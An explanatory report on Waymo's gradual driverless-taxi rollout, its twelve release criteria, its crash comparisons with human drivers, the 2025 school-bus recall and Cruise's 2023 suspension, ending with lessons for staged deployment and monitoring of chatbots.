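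Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, with a trained driver in each car ready to take over. It made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015, but safety drivers were present for most of the 20 million miles it had covered by 2020. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

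Waymo's employees usually ride in a new area before the public does. Employees began riding on motorways in January 2024, and the public in November 2025. It makes sense to leave motorways until late because a car that can't handle a situation can often stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping in fast traffic can cause a crash.

Waymo has also narrowed its service at times. In 2026 it recalled software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While engineers worked on a repair, the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. Every affected car had these restrictions by April 20, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

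### Waymo's twelve release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new version of its driving system.

| Area | Criteria | How Waymo judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Staff identify hazards and possible attacks, reduce the serious ones, and test each written requirement |
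| Crashes | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; high-severity assessment | Simulated conflicts, compared with an attentive and sober driver; predicted crashes per million miles, compared with human rates; tests of situations likely to cause grave injuries |
| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users | Target rates for improper stops and for breaking traffic rules; a review of events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
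| Finding and fixing faults | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Staff rate each fault by its worst plausible result, resolve serious risks by a deadline, and monitor the cars on the road |

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numbers because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo examines but not how good a result has to be.

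Waymo weighs its twelve criteria by judgement and gives none of them formal priority, so a strong result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. A single failing indicator seldom leads Waymo to call the risk unreasonable. However, a single event can block a release or restrict cars already on the road, and Favarò and colleagues confirm that both have happened. Waymo therefore uses vetoes in practice, but it has no fixed list of tests that block a launch if failed, so strong results could still offset weak ones in the way that went wrong with GPT-4o.

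The specialist in charge of each method proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. A separate team writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in the process, but it too works for Waymo.

The board also sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, divides the miles among cities, and approves a plan for introducing the new version gradually. Limiting exposure this way is close to applying the exposure formula in the worked example. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million driverless miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 3 million miles a week would have one such crash about every 30 weeks, and doubling the weekly mileage would halve the interval.

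### The comparison with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, written largely by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers.

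Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
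| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

IIHS, which has no taxi business, found a smaller but still large difference. It estimated which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That was 68% below the human rate. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but it drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance at the study's average rate.

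Much of the dispute over these results is about which human drivers to compare the taxis with. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the average driver includes drunk people and people in old cars. A taxi could be safer than that average and still be more dangerous than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo can answer the objection about old cars. In a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, it had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer vehicles. But nobody has good figures for the miles that sober people drive, so the objection about drunk drivers remains unanswered.

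Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be a fairer comparison, since Waymo would replace them. Impact NYC argued in 2026 that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects this. Waymo's rate is based on only three such crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. That makes it hard to rank Waymo against another fairly safe group.

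Unreported crashes affect the comparison less. Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury rate upward to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that Americans don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although night driving is riskier. None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries.

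### Whether the data limit the rate of deaths

By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's other crash figures include every crash regardless of fault, and by that rule this death counts too.

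With one death, the upper confidence bound after 271.3 million miles is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human drivers' rate of 1.09. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes had killed one person each, the bound would be about 2.9. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category.

One death raises the distance required by RAND's test from 275 million miles to about 435 million. NHTSA records that Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and it has since averaged more than 3 million a week. At that pace it would reach 435 million around the middle of 2027, if nobody else died. Koopman once estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death, based on its mileage at the time.

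Even then, the result would be only a rough guide. The national death rate includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so the average could be good even if a new release were dangerous. The 95% fall in crashes causing serious injury or death makes a lower death rate likely, but the data on deaths alone do not yet establish it.

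### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release dated August 20. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and move off. The criteria on impeded progress and on the rules of the road can conflict, and here the software wrongly put the first ahead of the second.

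Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a repair in stages between November 5 and 17, then issued a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fault first appeared in the August release, so rolling that release back might have ended it sooner, but the report has no information on whether Waymo considered this.

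The Austin school district asked Waymo for a different precaution, which was to stop operating around schools while children were arriving or leaving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That would have reduced driving in the situations that mattered most for safety, with little effect on the rest of the service.

According to The Robot Report, the district recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district it had updated the software. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports six more in Atlanta. None of these 25 passes led to a collision, but that is weak reassurance because, by the formula from the worked example, it is compatible with a collision in as many as one pass in nine.

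*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case from January 12, 2026 that had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Fixing the software's priorities could not have prevented this, because the person serving as a safeguard made the mistake.

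On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new "recall query" into whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry is not a finding against the company, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

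The repair did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while later incidents had much longer to accumulate in a growing fleet. If Waymo's cars met five times as many stopped school buses in the later period, and 60% of the incidents happened then, the failure rate per bus would have fallen by 70%. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change, because Waymo has not published how many stopped school buses its cars meet, and the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny (2026) points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*.

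After the repair, Waymo said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. That may be true, but human drivers set a low standard. In the January case, five of them passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this and still decided to recall the software. For a fault that could kill a child, a fixed ceiling on illegal passes per stopped bus would be better than a comparison with the average driver.

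None of these incidents appears in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit. Waymo's injury record and its school-bus record can both be accurate.

### Cruise and a release reversed

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, expanded its service in stages until a crash in October 2023 led to a complete halt. In August 2023 California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

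On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department judged the cars unsafe for public use and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information about them. Cruise soon paused driverless operations in every other city, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

The crash revealed a dangerous response, pulling over with a person under the car, that could happen again in any car with the same software. One crash could not show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers on average, but the risk of a repeat was a good reason to stop the service either way. The accusation about information also mattered, because a regulator cannot safely allow a staged release if it cannot rely on the company's reports.

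Cruise's record remains hard to compare with Waymo's because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the distance they drive. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include every company that reports crashes but cannot show which one crashes least often.

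### What carries over to language models

A developer that hosts its own model can copy much of Waymo's procedure. It can cap total use, allow more use where the evidence is better, and add one new permission at a time so that it knows which change to suspect when something fails. Because it controls every copy of the model, it can also fix them all quickly, as Waymo did with the 3,067 vehicles it owned. But the evidence it collects will usually be much poorer than Waymo's.

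| | Driverless taxis | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles, which Waymo publishes | Conversations, which the developer can count but which vary greatly in risk |
| Signs of severe harm | Injuries, airbags, police reports | Often none that the developer can see |
| Human comparison | Crash rates for the same cities | No agreed equivalent |
| Deliberate attempts to cause failure | Uncommon | Routine |
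| Worst plausible result of one failure | Usually a few deaths | Possibly thousands, if the model helps with a weapon |

The difference in the second row matters most. An airbag goes off whether or not anyone at Waymo thinks the crash was serious. If someone closes a chat and later comes to harm, the developer gets no signal, and relatives may never read the conversation.

Waymo's school-bus failures became known even though they hurt nobody, partly because the buses carried cameras that the company did not control. Few outsiders can observe a chatbot this way. An AI company could partly make up for this by letting independent reviewers examine a random sample of sensitive conversations, with users' consent and their names removed, and count the dangerous replies, including those that harmed nobody.

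Chatbots are also harder than driverless taxis to compare with humans. Waymo can estimate how many people would have been hurt if ordinary drivers had covered the same miles. A developer making the same comparison for a chatbot that talks to suicidal users would have to know what those users would have done without it. Some would have called a friend or a helpline, and others would have talked to nobody. A randomised trial could answer part of the question, but it would have to be very large to detect a change in deaths.

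A long clean record is weaker evidence of safety from misuse than of safety on the road. Attackers keep changing their methods, whereas Waymo's next million miles will probably resemble its last million, apart from new cities and new software.
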